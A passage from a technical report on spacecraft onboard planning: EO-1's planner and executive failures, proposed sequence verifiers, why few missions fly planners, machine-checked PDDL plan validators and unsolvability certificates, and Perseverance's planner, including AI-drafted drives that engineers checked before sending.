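Tran and colleagues describe four cases. In the first, on 1 April 2004, the satellite photographed Prudhoe Bay in Alaska and copied the image from the recorder into memory for analysis. The copying worked, but a bug in the flight software's handling of time made the executive treat it as failed. The first analysis was due immediately, and the planner had already committed to it and could no longer withdraw it, but the executive would not start it. The planner removed a second analysis, due an hour later, from the plan.

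Tran and colleagues say this demonstrates that the layers kept the satellite safe. It does show that the executive could stop an activity when the planner was too slow to cancel it. But the image was fine, so both layers prevented an analysis that would have succeeded.

On 15 July 2004 the executive refused to start a downlink. Its model required the transmitter's voltage and current to be at the correct level before the transmitter was switched on, but they reach that level only afterwards. The tests had missed the mistake because the ground copy of the satellite had no transmitter and always reported the "on" values. Operators started the downlink by hand, and the team deleted the constraint. The executive also refused the next command, which was to erase the recorder, because a correct constraint required the images to reach the ground first.

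In January 2005 a mistaken constraint in the planner had a similar effect. The model allowed the transmitter to go only from off to on or from on to off. When operators switched the transmitter on for an unscheduled contact, the planner deleted the next planned contact because it would have switched on a transmitter that was already on. The operators soon switched the transmitter off, but the planner did not restore the contact because it was now too close. The team removed this constraint as well, after deciding that this posed no risk to the satellite.

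The fourth case, in February 2005, was harmless. The satellite closed an instrument's cover, but the processor was so busy that the executive missed the confirmation and sent the command again.

In all four cases, the software blocked, dropped or repeated an activity because it had wrong information or a wrong constraint. The mistaken rejections made EO-1 miss contacts and analyses. None of the four cases shows a layer stopping a command that would have damaged the satellite. The safe record could mean that the lower layers caught dangerous commands in cases Tran and colleagues did not describe, or that the planner never issued a dangerous command.

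### Checking the whole sequence aboard

EO-1's executive checked each command as it came due. Under two later proposals, the satellite would check a whole sequence before running its first command.

Fellinger (2014), in *Model-Based Verification of Autonomous Onboard Planning Systems*, proposed that a satellite simulate its own plans. The planner would produce several alternatives, and a simulator would calculate the satellite's future states under each one, then rate each plan for safety and contribution to the mission's goals. Fellinger intended to connect a planner under development at the University of Würzburg to a simulator that his research group had originally built to diagnose faults aboard a satellite.

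In *Formal Approach for the Verification of Onboard Autonomous Functions in Observation Satellites*, Mussot, Dal Zilio and colleagues (2020) described satellites that receive hundreds or thousands of timed commands from the ground, four to eight times a day. They wanted operators to send short requests instead, such as one to download an image. Onboard software would expand each request into as many as eleven commands and fit them into the stored sequence. Fitting them in well is a planning problem, and they expected that proving such software safe would be very complex. They proposed to treat the modified sequence as coming from an untrusted source, as in Necula's scheme, and to check it with a small verifier.

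The verifier represents each piece of equipment as a diagram of states. The modulator, which prepares the radio signal, can be off, switching on, on, or switching off. Conditions link the diagrams. For example, the amplifier must be on when the command to switch on the modulator arrives, and the modulator must stay on throughout a transmission. The verifier steps through the sequence one clock cycle at a time and updates every diagram. It rejects the sequence if a condition fails or if equipment receives a command that it can't process in its current state. Suppose the modulator needs 16 seconds to switch on. If the sequence starts switching it on at second 30 and starts transmission at second 40, the verifier rejects the sequence because the modulator will not be on until second 46.

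Mussot and colleagues wanted the verifier to be sound, and they based their argument for its soundness on how it is built. Engineers write the diagrams from the satellite's requirements in a small language designed for the purpose. In the test case, three pages of requirements became a two-page description, which people reviewed in a day. A program translates the description into Lustre, a language for control software, and a certified compiler turns the Lustre code into several thousand lines of C. Mussot and colleagues had not proved the translation into Lustre correct, and relied on review and tests instead.

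The verifier's description comes from the requirements, not the planner's model, so the verifier does not repeat the model's mistakes the way EO-1's generated checks did. But if the requirements wrongly give the modulator's switching time as 10 seconds, the verifier will accept the transmission at second 40.

Both proposals step a model of the satellite through the commands, so the verifier is also a kind of simulator. Its model leaves out memory addresses and the camera's geometry, and it would accept a sequence that photographed the wrong place. Fellinger's simulator is meant to judge whether a plan serves the mission, so it might catch this error. But a detailed simulator is much larger than two pages of state diagrams, and all of it becomes part of the trusted base. It also outputs a rating, so someone has to decide what safety rating is high enough.

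If a plan was rejected, Fellinger's satellite could turn to its next alternative plan. The satellite that Mussot and colleagues describe could keep its existing sequence, which operators had verified on the ground, and lose only the new request.

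## Why few spacecraft carried a planner

Operators relied on Earth Observing One's planner for more than twelve years, but few later missions adopted one. Chien wrote in 2022 that only a small fraction of space missions carry significant autonomy software, and only some of that software does planning. AEGIS, for example, has flown on three Mars rover missions. It searches wide-angle images for targets that meet the scientists' criteria and points a narrow-view instrument at them, but it does not plan the rover's daily activities.

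### Planners that have flown

Most of the dates below come from a list that Reich and Chien published in February 2025. The list contains only American missions, so the table may omit others. A CubeSat is a small, cheap satellite built from standard 10-centimetre cubes.

| Spacecraft | Planner | Dates | Time in use | Trial or routine use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Space 1 (NASA probe) | Remote Agent planner | May 1999 | About 48 hours | Trial |
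| Earth Observing One (NASA satellite) | CASPER | 2003–2017 | Over 12 years | Trial, then routine from November 2004 |
| IPEX (NASA CubeSat) | CASPER | 2013–2014 | 14 months | Trial |
| ASTERIA (NASA CubeSat) | MEXEC | 4–20 September 2019 | Just over two weeks | Trial |
| OPS-SAT (European CubeSat) | Timeline-based planner | About 2020 | Unknown | Trial |
| YAM-3 (commercial satellite) | APS | From June 2021 | Unknown | Trial |
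| Perseverance (NASA rover) | Onboard planner | Since 5 October 2023 | About three years so far | Routine |

The evidence for OPS-SAT and YAM-3 is thinner than for the rest. In *Goal-oriented Onboard Autonomous Operations*, Silva, Guerreiro and colleagues (2020) described a planner for OPS-SAT that would build schedules around what the satellite's image classifier found. They called it the first attempt to use artificial intelligence for onboard autonomy on a flying European Space Agency mission, and announced first results from orbit. The claim that APS ran on YAM-3 comes from the vendor of APS, Orbit Logic, in *On-Board Autonomous Planning System*.

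Germany's space agency built an onboard planning experiment, VAMOS, for the fire-detecting satellite BIROS, which went into orbit in 2016. eoPortal's *BIROS (Bi-spectral InfraRed Optical System)* lists VAMOS among the satellite's experiments, which shows that the agency meant to run it but not whether it did.

Reich and Chien expected two lunar projects to fly in 2025, but neither did. CADRE, a group of small JPL rovers that will use MEXEC, is to travel on the lander mission IM-3, which NASA's schedule lists for early 2027, according to Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026). Intuitive Machines attributes the mission's rising costs mainly to schedule delays and to waiting for its own lunar satellite, so the delay is not evidence of trouble with the planner. MoonRanger now has a place on a 2029 mission, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie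 Mellon’s MoonRanger Slated To Fly on 2029 Lunar Mission*. The university describes software that finds the rover a path across the surface, which is navigation rather than activity planning, so MoonRanger may not belong in the table even after it flies.

Only two spacecraft in the table used a planner routinely, and both were already working well without one when they began using it. EO-1 had been in orbit for three years, and Perseverance's team had run the rover on fixed sequences for more than 500 Martian days.

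### Distrust among mission managers

Researchers who build this software often blame distrust. Freed, Bonasso and colleagues, from three NASA centres and TRACLabs, a company that develops such software, wrote in *Trusted Autonomy for Spaceflight Systems* that mission managers usually see intelligent control software as an unacceptable risk and decide not to fly it. They regarded even the Remote Agent and EO-1 as partial exceptions. The Remote Agent was supposed to control Deep Space 1 for the whole mission but got only partial control, for a short period when little was at stake. EO-1 received its planner only after it had completed its main mission.

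Freed and colleagues thought managers had good reasons for leaving planners off spacecraft. The software makes decisions that are hard to inspect. It often comes from a research group that chose its features partly to publish something new, and such code is seldom good enough to fly. If a project writes its own software instead, the mission is the first to use it. Spacecraft also lack two safeguards that airliner autopilots have, which are long flight tests and a pilot who can take over or land early if the autopilot fails.

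According to Brat and Jonsson, the managers' rule was to fly what had already flown successfully. They recalled the two Mars missions of 1998, an orbiter and a lander that together cost over $300 million. NASA lost both, although the systems aboard were fairly simple. The rule is reasonable after such losses, but it prevents a new planner from building up the flight record it needs to qualify.

Freed and colleagues argued that long use builds trust more effectively than anything else. Their example was a water recycling system that NASA tested on the ground for future space habitats. A program with a planner at its top level ran the system's roughly 200 sensors and actuators. At first, the engineers insisted that someone stay overnight to watch it, but after three months they let it run alone. Over the test it ran unattended for 6,684 of 6,768 hours. The engineers had watched the software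 work, though no one had proved it correct. They could command any pump or valve themselves, and they could walk up to the machine, which spacecraft operators can't do.

EO-1's long use of a planner did not lead to many more planners, which suggests that long use alone is not enough to overcome distrust. IPEX reused EO-1's planner, but the next spacecraft in the table to use one routinely was Perseverance, almost 19 years after EO-1's operators had adopted theirs, and Perseverance's team wrote new software. Freed and colleagues said that experience counts most when the earlier application is similar, and EO-1, a satellite that photographed volcanoes, was not much like a rover. So distrust may have to be overcome separately for each type of mission.

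All of this evidence is testimony. Freed and colleagues reported managers' opinions without a survey, and they had a stake in the explanation because they developed the software. They also gave no reason for the cut to the Remote Agent's role. Distrust may have contributed, but the cut came when Deep Space 1 replaced its main flight software, so there could also have been other causes.

A project that distrusts the software can also restrict what it is able to do. SONATE, a German technology satellite, carried an autonomy system called ASAP alongside other experiments that had to be protected from it. According to eoPortal, the satellite's main data system would block any unauthorized attempt by ASAP to control the satellite, and the operators would enable ASAP's functions in stages.

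### The cost of testing

Mussot and colleagues wrote that architects of critical systems tend to resist autonomy because it makes validation more complex and so more expensive. The published schedules are consistent with this claim. JPL began developing Perseverance's planner in 2016, started the formal test campaign in October 2021 and put the planner into operation two years later.

JPL also dropped a feature partly because of the testing it would have required. Perseverance keeps working while its planner computes a new schedule, so the planner must leave alone any activity due to start within a certain period, called the commit window. If a run takes 20 seconds and the window is 60, the planner loses some chances to use time freed by an earlier activity. JPL developed a model to predict how long each run would take, which would have let the planner shorten the window for quick runs. The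 team decided that the gains did not justify the added flight software, including its verification and validation, and flew a fixed window. This recorded decision concerned one feature and does not show that any mission rejected a whole planner because of the testing required.

A planner's cost could be hard to recover through savings. The Remote Agent cost $8 million, and JPL credited the software on EO-1 with saving about $1 million a year. At that rate, a mission would have to run for eight years to recover the Remote Agent's cost. This rough comparison leaves out the value of extra observations, and later planners cost less than the first because they can reuse the search engine. But many missions last only two or three years, and a planner on one of those would have to be justified mainly by its science.

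Testing is cheaper on simple spacecraft. IPEX had no active control of its orientation, so its planner had fewer constraints to respect. Its flight computer ran Linux, like the developers' workstations, so tests on the ground closely matched conditions in orbit. Marszk, Oerther and colleagues report that OPS-SAT, which was built to try out software, hosted 285 experiments from 134 teams between 2019 and 2024, and that operators could load new software, run it and collect the results within a day. Losing a CubeSat also costs far less than losing a rover. These differences may be why four of the seven spacecraft in the table were CubeSats or small commercial satellites.

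### Slow processors

Perseverance's processor executes about 133 million instructions a second, and Reich and Chien say that a modern phone has 50 times the computing power. The planner shares this processor with other critical software. To keep each run below an estimated 30 seconds, its designers made it place activities one at a time and never change an earlier choice. The Remote Agent's planner revised earlier choices and took 50 to 90 minutes to produce a plan.

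These planners flew despite slow processors, so slow processors alone cannot explain why others did not. Slow processors have mainly limited what a planner can do, and so how much a mission gains from it. For example, a planner that never reconsiders a choice may leave out an activity that a better search would have fitted in.

Faster processors are also reaching space. MoonRanger will carry an Nvidia processor, and Orbit Logic has tested APS on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer. If slow processors were the main obstacle, planners should become common as such hardware spreads. It is too early to tell whether that will happen, but JPL still listed onboard planning as future work in FAME, its project for coordinating observations by many satellites.

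A plan checker needs much less computing power than a planner. Mussot and colleagues chose a checker partly because satellite processors cannot run the heavy simulations that engineers use to validate sequences on the ground.

### When the ground can plan in time

Many missions have little use for an onboard planner. Freed and colleagues point out that timed commands work well for a probe cruising between planets, because celestial mechanics predicts most of what will change. Satellites that photograph a fixed list of places are also largely predictable.

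The case for onboard planning is stronger when an unexpected event matters only briefly. Wörle and Lenzen (2013) explained in *Ground Assisted Onboard Planning Autonomy with VAMOS* that a satellite planned from the ground needs at least two ground station contacts to react to an event, one to send down the data and the next to receive new commands.

Mussot and colleagues describe four to eight ground contacts a day. If these are evenly spaced, a satellite with four contacts takes 6 to 12 hours to react, and one with eight takes 3 to 6 hours. These delays are short enough for mapping a forest's growth over a season but may be too long for following a fire. An extra ground station would also shorten the delay, without the need to verify a planner.

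Software can also do the planning on Earth. From 2004, the team running the Mars Exploration Rovers Spirit and Opportunity used a program called MAPGEN to help prepare the plan it sent to each rover at the start of the Martian day. Brat and Jonsson write that people had previously done this work essentially by hand, which limited how many alternatives they could compare. MAPGEN reduced the work, sped it up and increased the scientific return.

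The rover team checked every plan from MAPGEN, an untrusted planner, before transmitting it. People are slower than a checking program, and they are not a sound checker because they sometimes miss violations. But they can catch some shared-model errors because they know things that are missing from the domain model. For example, an engineer who had watched the wheels slip the day before could reject a drive that satisfied every constraint in the software.

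Even with this review, managers did not accept MAPGEN easily. Brat and Jonsson say validation was one of the critical obstacles. Careful testing eventually met the mission's requirements, but they thought the process clearly needed improvement. They do not explain why a mission would worry so much about software whose output it reviewed. One likely reason is that a reviewer can't be relied on to find a rare violation in a crowded plan. Another is that the team had only a few hours each day, so it could lose a day's work if the program failed to return a plan, even if the program never returned a bad one.

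The MAPGEN case therefore weakens the claim that checking each plan would be enough for managers to accept planners. But the evidence is a single account by researchers who were arguing for better validation tools.

### No accepted way to certify

Brat and Jonsson attributed the rarity of autonomous systems in space to reluctance to change and a gap in the technology for certifying how such systems behave. The two are related, because a manager with no agreed standard of evidence has little choice but to rely on past flights.

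The Remote Agent, EO-1 and Perseverance teams each designed their own test campaign, and none produced a number that a manager could compare with another project's. Chien's survey found that most of the effort on past autonomy software went into testing and reviews, and that formal methods were mostly limited to static analysis.

A planner could fly without formal certification, but every project had to justify using one from scratch. A sound plan checker could give projects a shared standard, because the claim "no plan that breaks these rules will run" has the same form on every spacecraft. The rules would still differ between spacecraft, and someone would have to approve them.

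### Chien's four obstacles

Chien gives four reasons why engineers rarely use formal methods to verify space autonomy: specification, representation, tractability and expertise. He was writing mainly about proving software correct before flight. Checking individual plans instead changes these obstacles to different degrees.

Checking each plan takes less specification than proving the planner correct, because it does not require a formal description of the planning algorithm. It still requires the conditions for a correct plan and a description of how each activity changes the spacecraft, and safety depends most on those two parts.

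Space missions are hard to represent because they often combine geometry, continuously varying quantities such as battery charge, and several time systems at different resolutions. Checking one plan is easier than verifying the planner because the plan gives most of the unknowns values. Suppose a telescope has 200 possible targets and must never sweep past the Sun as it turns. There are 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible turns between targets, and whether each is safe also depends on the date. A plan with 15 turns on known dates requires only 15 calculations, though the checker still needs a correct description of the geometry.

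Checking each plan largely removes the obstacle of tractability, because a checker examines only the order of activities in that plan, not every order that might occur. Some of the obstacle returns if the executive may change when activities start. If each of 20 activities can start early, on time or late, one plan allows 3^20, or about 3.5 billion, timetables. Known methods avoid listing all the timetables when the constraints only limit the time between pairs of events, but limits on power or heat make checking harder.

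**Expertise.** Chien notes that world-class specialists carried out the formal analysis of the Curiosity rover's concurrent code. A mission needs such people to build a checker and prove it sound, but not to check each plan. The specialists could also reuse the general parts of that work on another spacecraft, as Mussot and colleagues intended with their modelling language. Someone must still describe each spacecraft, which Freed and colleagues say is difficult because software specialists don't know the spacecraft and spacecraft engineers don't know the notation. The Remote Agent's developers wrote its models in consultation with engineers and revised them many times, partly because the engineers' understanding kept changing. Their final report recommended simpler languages so that spacecraft experts could write the models directly.

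### How much of the rarity verification explains

For some missions, the lack of need for a planner or the cost of one matters more than verification. A probe in its cruise phase, or a satellite that photographs the same fields every week, would have little reason to carry a planner even if a sound checker with a correct specification were free. Teams with CubeSats have already flown planners without a formal guarantee.

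If checking plans were free, the missions most likely to start using planners would be expensive ones in places that operators can't predict or reach quickly, such as rovers and spacecraft that watch for short-lived events. Planners have probably been rare on these missions mainly because they are hard to verify and expensive to test. Perseverance supports this explanation, since its operators had an obvious use for a planner and still took seven years to develop and test one. Even with a free checker, the planner might still find no plan when the spacecraft needs one.

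This division is a judgement, because nobody has counted the missions that considered a planner and rejected it, or recorded their reasons. There is fairly strong evidence that ground planning is often sufficient, since most missions already work that way. The evidence that distrust and the lack of an accepted standard played a part comes from what researchers in the field have said about managers, who may remember their reasons differently.

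## Plan validators with machine-checked proofs, 2003–2025

A sound plan checker would let every project make the same claim about its plans, but someone first has to show that it is sound. The Remote Agent team tested its checker by inserting errors into good plans, but this showed only that the checker caught errors of those kinds. Researchers in automated planning have since proved some plan checkers correct, using software that verifies each step of the proof. Their checkers read PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, the standard language for problems in planning competitions.

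### How VAL steps through a plan

Most planning competitions have used a validator called VAL. Richard Howey and Derek Long presented a PDDL validation tool in 2003, and with Maria Fox they described VAL in 2004. VAL follows a definition that Fox and Long published in 2003 for plans whose activities take time and can overlap.

The standard test problem MatchCellar shows the method. Someone in a dark cellar has to mend fuses by the light of a match that burns for five seconds. Each repair takes two seconds, needs light throughout and keeps the person's hands busy. Suppose there are two fuses and a planner returns a plan to light the match at 0 seconds, mend fuse A from 0 to 2 seconds, and mend fuse B from 2.5 to 4.5 seconds.

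VAL replaces each activity with instantaneous events that mark its start, mark its end, and check in between that its conditions still hold. It then goes through the events in order.

| Second | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Match and repair A start; they need an unused match and free hands | Light on, hands busy |
| 1 | Repair A needs light | Holds |
| 2 | Repair A ends | Fuse A mended, hands free |
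| 2.5 | Repair B starts; it needs free hands | Hands busy |
| 3.5 | Repair B needs light | Holds |
| 4.5 | Repair B ends | Fuse B mended, hands free |
| 5 | Match goes out | Dark |

Both fuses are mended at the end, so VAL accepts the plan. It needs to check for light only once during each repair, because nothing else starts or ends in the meantime. If the match went out halfway through a repair, VAL would have two intervals to check, and the check in the dark interval would fail.

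The definition also requires interfering events to happen at different times. Two events interfere if one changes a fact that the other needs, or if one makes a fact true and the other makes it false. For example, repair B cannot start at exactly 2, because it needs free hands and the end of repair A frees them at that moment. The outcome would depend on which event came first.

### Two readings of the same plan

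Fox and Long's definition leaves open how far apart interfering events must be. They thought a validator could only test times to within some tolerance, which users can set in VAL. Suppose the match burned for only 4.005 seconds. The person could mend fuse A from 0 to 2 and fuse B from 2.005 to 4.005. VAL would reject this plan with a tolerance of 0.01 seconds but accept it with a tolerance of 0.001.

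Abdulaziz and Koller treat such a rejection as an error, and their definition allows any gap greater than zero. On a spacecraft, though, requiring a minimum gap may be more realistic. Earth Observing One's executive received data four times a second, so it could not have confirmed that one activity had ended before starting another five milliseconds later. A plan that depends on an arbitrarily small gap may therefore fail when executed, even though it meets their definition.

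PDDL itself is also ambiguous. It lets a modeller declare that an object is one of several types, but doesn't specify whether an activity that accepts only some of those types can use the object. Suppose a vehicle is "either a rover or a lander", and an activity accepts "either a rover or an orbiter". One validator might allow the vehicle because both lists include a rover, while another might refuse it because the vehicle could be a lander. Abdulaziz and Koller take the strict reading, which they inherited from a validator that Abdulaziz and Lammich had proved correct in 2018 for plans without durations.

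### From a definition to a proved program

VAL implements the complicated rules for overlapping activities in C++, which makes them harder to inspect. Abdulaziz and Koller therefore defined a correct plan separately from the program that checks plans, and proved that the program agrees with the definition.

They worked in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which the user supplies the main steps of a proof and the software fills in the details and checks them. The work had four stages.

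1. They wrote a definition of a correct plan in Isabelle's logic. It describes the states that the plan should pass through but gives no procedure for computing them.
2. They proved this definition equivalent to Fox and Long's, which reads more like a program. Here they found that they could drop some details. For example, Fox and Long place the check for light exactly midway between two events, but any moment in the interval gives the same answer, because nothing changes there.
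3. They wrote a checking program and proved that it follows the definition.
4. They replaced the mathematical sets in the program with efficient data structures, using an Isabelle tool that also supplies the proof that the replacement is correct. Isabelle then generated code that a computer can run.

In the notation used earlier, where C is the checker and S(x, p) means that plan p is correct for problem x, the resulting theorem is:

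for every x and every p, C(x, p) = accept if and only if S(x, p) is true.

This is stronger than soundness, which requires only that every accepted plan be correct, because the theorem also rules out rejecting a correct plan. Such rejections matter in flight, where Earth Observing One lost contacts and analyses to them. The theorem would not have prevented those losses, because the rejections came from wrong constraints and wrong information, and a proved checker would have applied the same constraints just as strictly.

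Abdulaziz and Koller ran two planners on problems from the 2014 planning competition and checked the resulting plans with both their own validator and VAL. Their validator was slower on every plan but never took more than a second. They expected it to be slower because many of the tricks programmers use to speed up ordinary code are hard to prove correct, and because it computes times as exact fractions.

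The two validators gave the same verdict every time, so the comparison exposed no errors in VAL. The agreement is reassuring, but the plans came from working planners and most were probably correct, so the comparison could have missed errors that would make VAL accept an incorrect plan. Feather's method of inserting errors into good plans would have been a harder test.

### What remains trusted

The proof rules out errors in the checker's own logic, but it depends on several other programs and two human-written texts.

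The most fundamental program is Isabelle itself, which is large, but only a small part of it, the kernel, can create a theorem. The other tools search for proofs and pass them to the kernel, so a bug in one of them can cause a proof to be refused but can't create a false theorem. Isabelle therefore applies the argument for checking results to proofs, since users don't have to trust the search.

The next is the code generator, which translates the proved program into an ordinary programming language. The result then depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor working correctly. Abdulaziz and Koller also wrote an unproved parser, which reads the problem and the plan from files. If it misreads a file, the checker's verdict applies to the wrong problem or plan. They kept the parser short so that people could check it by reading it.

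The first of the two texts is the definition of a correct plan. Its formula requires the conditions for an ongoing activity to hold at every event after the activity starts and before it ends. Suppose a two-second repair needs light, and the match goes out after one second. The condition holds at that event because the light has been on until then. The next event is the end of the repair, and the formula doesn't cover the dark second before it. A checker proved correct against this formula would accept a repair that finishes in the dark.

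To exclude that case, the formula has to include the end of the activity, which changes "less than" to "less than or equal to". The published formula has "less than", and a later paper from the same research group has "less than or equal to". The published sign is probably a misprint, because with it the two definitions that Abdulaziz and Koller proved equivalent would disagree about the dark repair. The authoritative version is the formal text in Isabelle, which would not have accepted the proof with that sign. But if the formal definition had contained the error from the start, and the program had copied it, every proof could have succeeded, and only a reader who knew what a repair needs would have noticed.

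The second text is the domain model. The validator reads it from the same PDDL file as the planner, so the proof does not protect against errors in that model.

### What a checker costs to prove

A checker should take less work to prove correct than a planner, and the sizes of some finished proofs allow a comparison. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2026; first released in October 2025) lists the approximate lines of Isabelle text in several projects, including its own, counting definitions and programs as well as proofs.

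| Project | Lines | Kind of planning |
|---|---|---|
| Plan validator | 3,000 | Without durations |
| Plan validator | 6,500 | With durations |
| Planner based on satisfiability solving | 17,500 | Without durations |
| Checker for claims that no plan exists | 43,200 | With durations and numbers |

As expected, the planner took more text than the validator among the projects without durations, almost six times as much. But the planner in the table is not what most people would call a verified planner.

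*Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning* (Abdulaziz and Kurz, 2020) describes a formally verified way to plan with a satisfiability solver, which takes a logical formula and looks for a way to make it true. A program picks a number of steps and writes a formula with a variable for each possible action and each fact at every step. The formula is true only if the initial facts hold, every action's conditions are met, facts change only through actions, and the goals hold at the end. Any assignment that makes the formula true therefore gives a plan.

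Abdulaziz and Kurz proved this translation and the checks on the solver's answer correct, but they did not verify the solver, which does the searching. So even the verified planner relies on checking the output of untrusted software. The 17,500 lines cover proofs of a translation and a more general kind of check, and the table has no entry for proving a planner's search correct. Wang and Abdulaziz think that verifying a complete solver that performs as well as the best unverified ones is most likely infeasible, because fast solvers contain so many optimisations. If they are right, the true ratio is much larger than six, or is meaningless because nobody will finish the larger proof.

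Lines of text are also a poor measure of labour. The temporal validator builds on the one without durations, and Wang and Abdulaziz attribute 43% of their lines to AI models, which wrote over 99% of the 15,800 lines that extend the work to numbers. This adds no risk to the proofs, since the kernel checks them whoever wrote them. But the AI models also wrote the extension's definitions of what a plan with numbers means, which take up about 800 lines. The kernel can't check whether a definition is the intended one, so these lines most need a human reader.

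### When the planner reports that no plan exists

With three fuses and one match, the cellar problem has no solution, because three repairs take six seconds and the match burns for five. If a planner reports that no plan exists, a plan validator cannot determine whether the planner is right or has a bug that makes it discard valid plans.

To show that a problem has no solution, the planner can supply a certificate instead of a plan. The certificate describes all the situations that can arise, and a checker confirms that none of them meets the goals. For the cellar, four descriptions are enough. Let x be the seconds since the match was lit and k the number of finished repairs.

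| Situation | What the certificate claims |
|---|---|
| Match not yet lit | k = 0, and no repair is under way |
| Match lit, hands free | x is at most 5 and at least 2k |
| Match lit, repair under way for y seconds | x is at most 5 and at least 2k + y |
| Match burnt out | k is at most 2, and no repair is under way |

The checker then makes three tests.

1. The problem starts in a listed situation, with the match unlit and no repairs finished.
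2. Every possible event leads from a listed situation to a listed situation. Lighting the match gives x = 0 and k = 0, which fits the second row. Starting a repair sets y to 0, so x is still at least 2k + y. While time passes, x and y grow together and the claim stays true. A repair finishes at y = 2, when x is at least 2k + 2, which is twice the new number of finished repairs. When the match goes out, x is 5, so 2k is at most 5 and k is at most 2. After that nobody can do a repair, because there is no light and no second match.
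3. No listed situation meets the goals. Three finished repairs would need x to be at least 6 while the match burns, or k to be 3 after it goes out, and the table excludes both.

The person in the cellar can never reach a state outside the table, and the goals lie outside it, so no plan exists. The checker examined only single events, without searching through sequences of them. It also didn't depend on how the table was found, though finding it was the difficult part.

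In 2017 Eriksson, Röger and Helmert designed certificates proving that a planning problem has no solution. The certificates stay short for large classes of problems whose actions have no durations, but no known kind of certificate is short for every unsolvable problem.

Wang and Abdulaziz handle durations by translating the planning problem into timed automata, the diagrams with clocks that Khatib and colleagues had used on a simplified planner model at NASA. Each activity becomes one automaton, and another tests whether the goals hold. An unverified model checker explores the combined automata and writes a certificate, then a checker that Wimmer and von Mutius had already proved correct examines the certificate. Khatib and colleagues had to trust their translation, but Wang and Abdulaziz proved that under theirs, the automata can reach the goal whenever a correct plan exists. So if the certificate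 shows that they can't reach it, there is no plan. Wang and Abdulaziz still trust an unproved program that fills in the names of the objects in each activity before the translation.

Tests show that these certificates are hard to find. Wang and Abdulaziz collected 397 impossible problems and gave each attempt 30 minutes and 48 gigabytes of memory. Their system settled 75 of them, or 19%, while the five unverified tools they compared it with settled between 2 and 146. On the match problems, the systems mostly did not treat the fuses as interchangeable, so they tried the repairs in every order. None of them found the general rule that the task is impossible whenever there are more than twice as many fuses as matches.

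Certificates that no plan exists would be most useful on the ground. In the Remote Agent's tests, failures to return a plan took the longest to diagnose, and a certificate would have shown immediately which cases were impossible. In flight, it matters less whether a problem is impossible or the planner failed to solve it, since the spacecraft has no plan to follow either way. The memory limit alone was about 1,500 times the memory the Remote Agent had for all its software.

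### What flight would need

A validator that took one second on a test computer would take about 100 seconds on a processor a hundred times slower. That would be acceptable for a planner like the Remote Agent's, which worked an hour or more ahead. Memory could be a bigger problem, because the proved validator allocates memory for its trees and exact fractions as it runs, whereas conventional flight software reserves all its memory at startup.

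A greater limitation is the range of problems the validators can represent. The temporal validator handles true-or-false facts and durations but no quantities, so it could not perform the battery check described earlier. The checker for impossible problems handles whole numbers, but they can change only when an activity starts or ends, so it cannot represent a battery that drains steadily during a drive. VAL covers continuous change, but nobody has proved it correct, and Wang and Abdulaziz list planning with continuous change as future work.

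Heat is harder still to check, because a motor's temperature depends on the heater, the time of day and what the motor did before. Engineers can simplify this into a fixed warm-up time, which the temporal validator could check, but the result would be only as reliable as that time. Similarly, a program could calculate in advance which turns keep a telescope away from the Sun and give the validator a list of permitted turns. That program, including the difficult geometry, would then become part of the trusted base.

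The validators also check one timetable, while the executives on Perseverance and Earth Observing One could start activities earlier or later than planned.

Spacecraft planners often use another form of model as well. MrSPOCK, which Cesta and colleagues built for Mars Express operators on the ground, represents the spacecraft as timelines, as the Remote Agent's planner did. It was in advanced testing in 2010, and its developers checked its plans with general model checkers instead of a PDDL validator. Translating MrSPOCK's domain model into PDDL would leave out a rule that its plans must follow. Mars Express needs a 90-minute maintenance period every two to five orbits, and the developers had written this rule into the program that searches for plans instead of the model. A validator that read only the model would accept a plan with six orbits between maintenance periods, even if the validator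 had been proved correct.

It is uncertain whether any mission has used a validator with a machine-checked proof. Abdulaziz and Koller report tests only on competition problems, and Wang and Abdulaziz only on benchmark problems from earlier research. Chien found in a 2022 survey of space autonomy that formal methods were mostly limited to static analysis, so such use before then is unlikely. Mussot and colleagues proposed the closest design meant for a satellite, a small verifier that they had not fully proved correct.

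## Perseverance: a tested onboard planner and AI-drafted drives, 2016–2026

Perseverance has used both strategies. JPL tested the rover's onboard planner for two years before relying on it, and the rover now follows schedules that nobody on Earth has seen. In December 2025 it also drove two routes drafted by Claude, a family of AI models from Anthropic. Nobody had verified Claude, so engineers checked its routes before sending them to Mars.

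### A planner designed for testing

Perseverance's executive checks once a second whether to change the start time of the next activity. The planner runs when a plan from Earth takes effect, when the rover wakes, and about once an hour while it stays awake. It also runs when events depart from the schedule, such as when an activity fails or ends much earlier than expected.

According to Parjan and Gaines, the planner schedules activities in order of priority, without looking ahead to the remaining ones or changing earlier choices.

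Suppose remote science has the highest priority, takes an hour and may run at any time between 11:00 and 13:00. A weather measurement comes second, also takes an hour, and must run between 11:00 and 12:00. The two can't overlap. If the planner puts remote science at 11:00, the weather measurement no longer fits, and the planner leaves it out. The Remote Agent's planner would have gone back and moved remote science to 12:00. Perseverance's operators have to foresee the problem and give the weather measurement the higher priority. They can do this because they know the order in which the planner places activities.

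Perseverance's planner makes one pass and stops. If the day is too full, it returns a schedule with fewer activities. This method produces worse schedules, but it avoids the long searches that made the Remote Agent's failures slow to diagnose.

To prove that the planner always stops, the team showed that the size of the input limits the work in each part of the algorithm. They first had to change how the planner decides when to switch on the motor heaters before a drive. The warm-up time depends on the time of day, because Martian mornings are colder than afternoons. An earlier design used root finding, which typically guesses an answer, measures the error and guesses again, and may never settle. The team replaced it with a table that the planner can read backwards, from the time when the motors must be warm to the time when heating must start, in a single lookup that always ends.

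Reich and Chien also give a formula for the planner's running time. With n activities, it has the form

an + bn² + cn³,

where a, b and c depend on such things as the number of warm-ups. Doubling the number of activities therefore multiplies the work by at most eight. The planner also limits n. Operators can send up to 100 activities, but the planner considers only some of them at a time and adds others as the first ones finish. The designers estimated a run at under 30 seconds, with 60 as the upper limit.

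Reich and Chien classify the termination proof as an informal method, unlike the machine-checked proofs of plan validators. The proof also doesn't show that the schedule is correct, since a planner that always stops could still schedule a drive during a radio pass.

The team relied on testing for correctness and chose algorithms, such as the fixed commit window, partly by how much testing they would need. When the planner finishes before the window ends, the executive starts activities early and recovers some of the time lost to the window.

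### Why replaying scenarios was not enough

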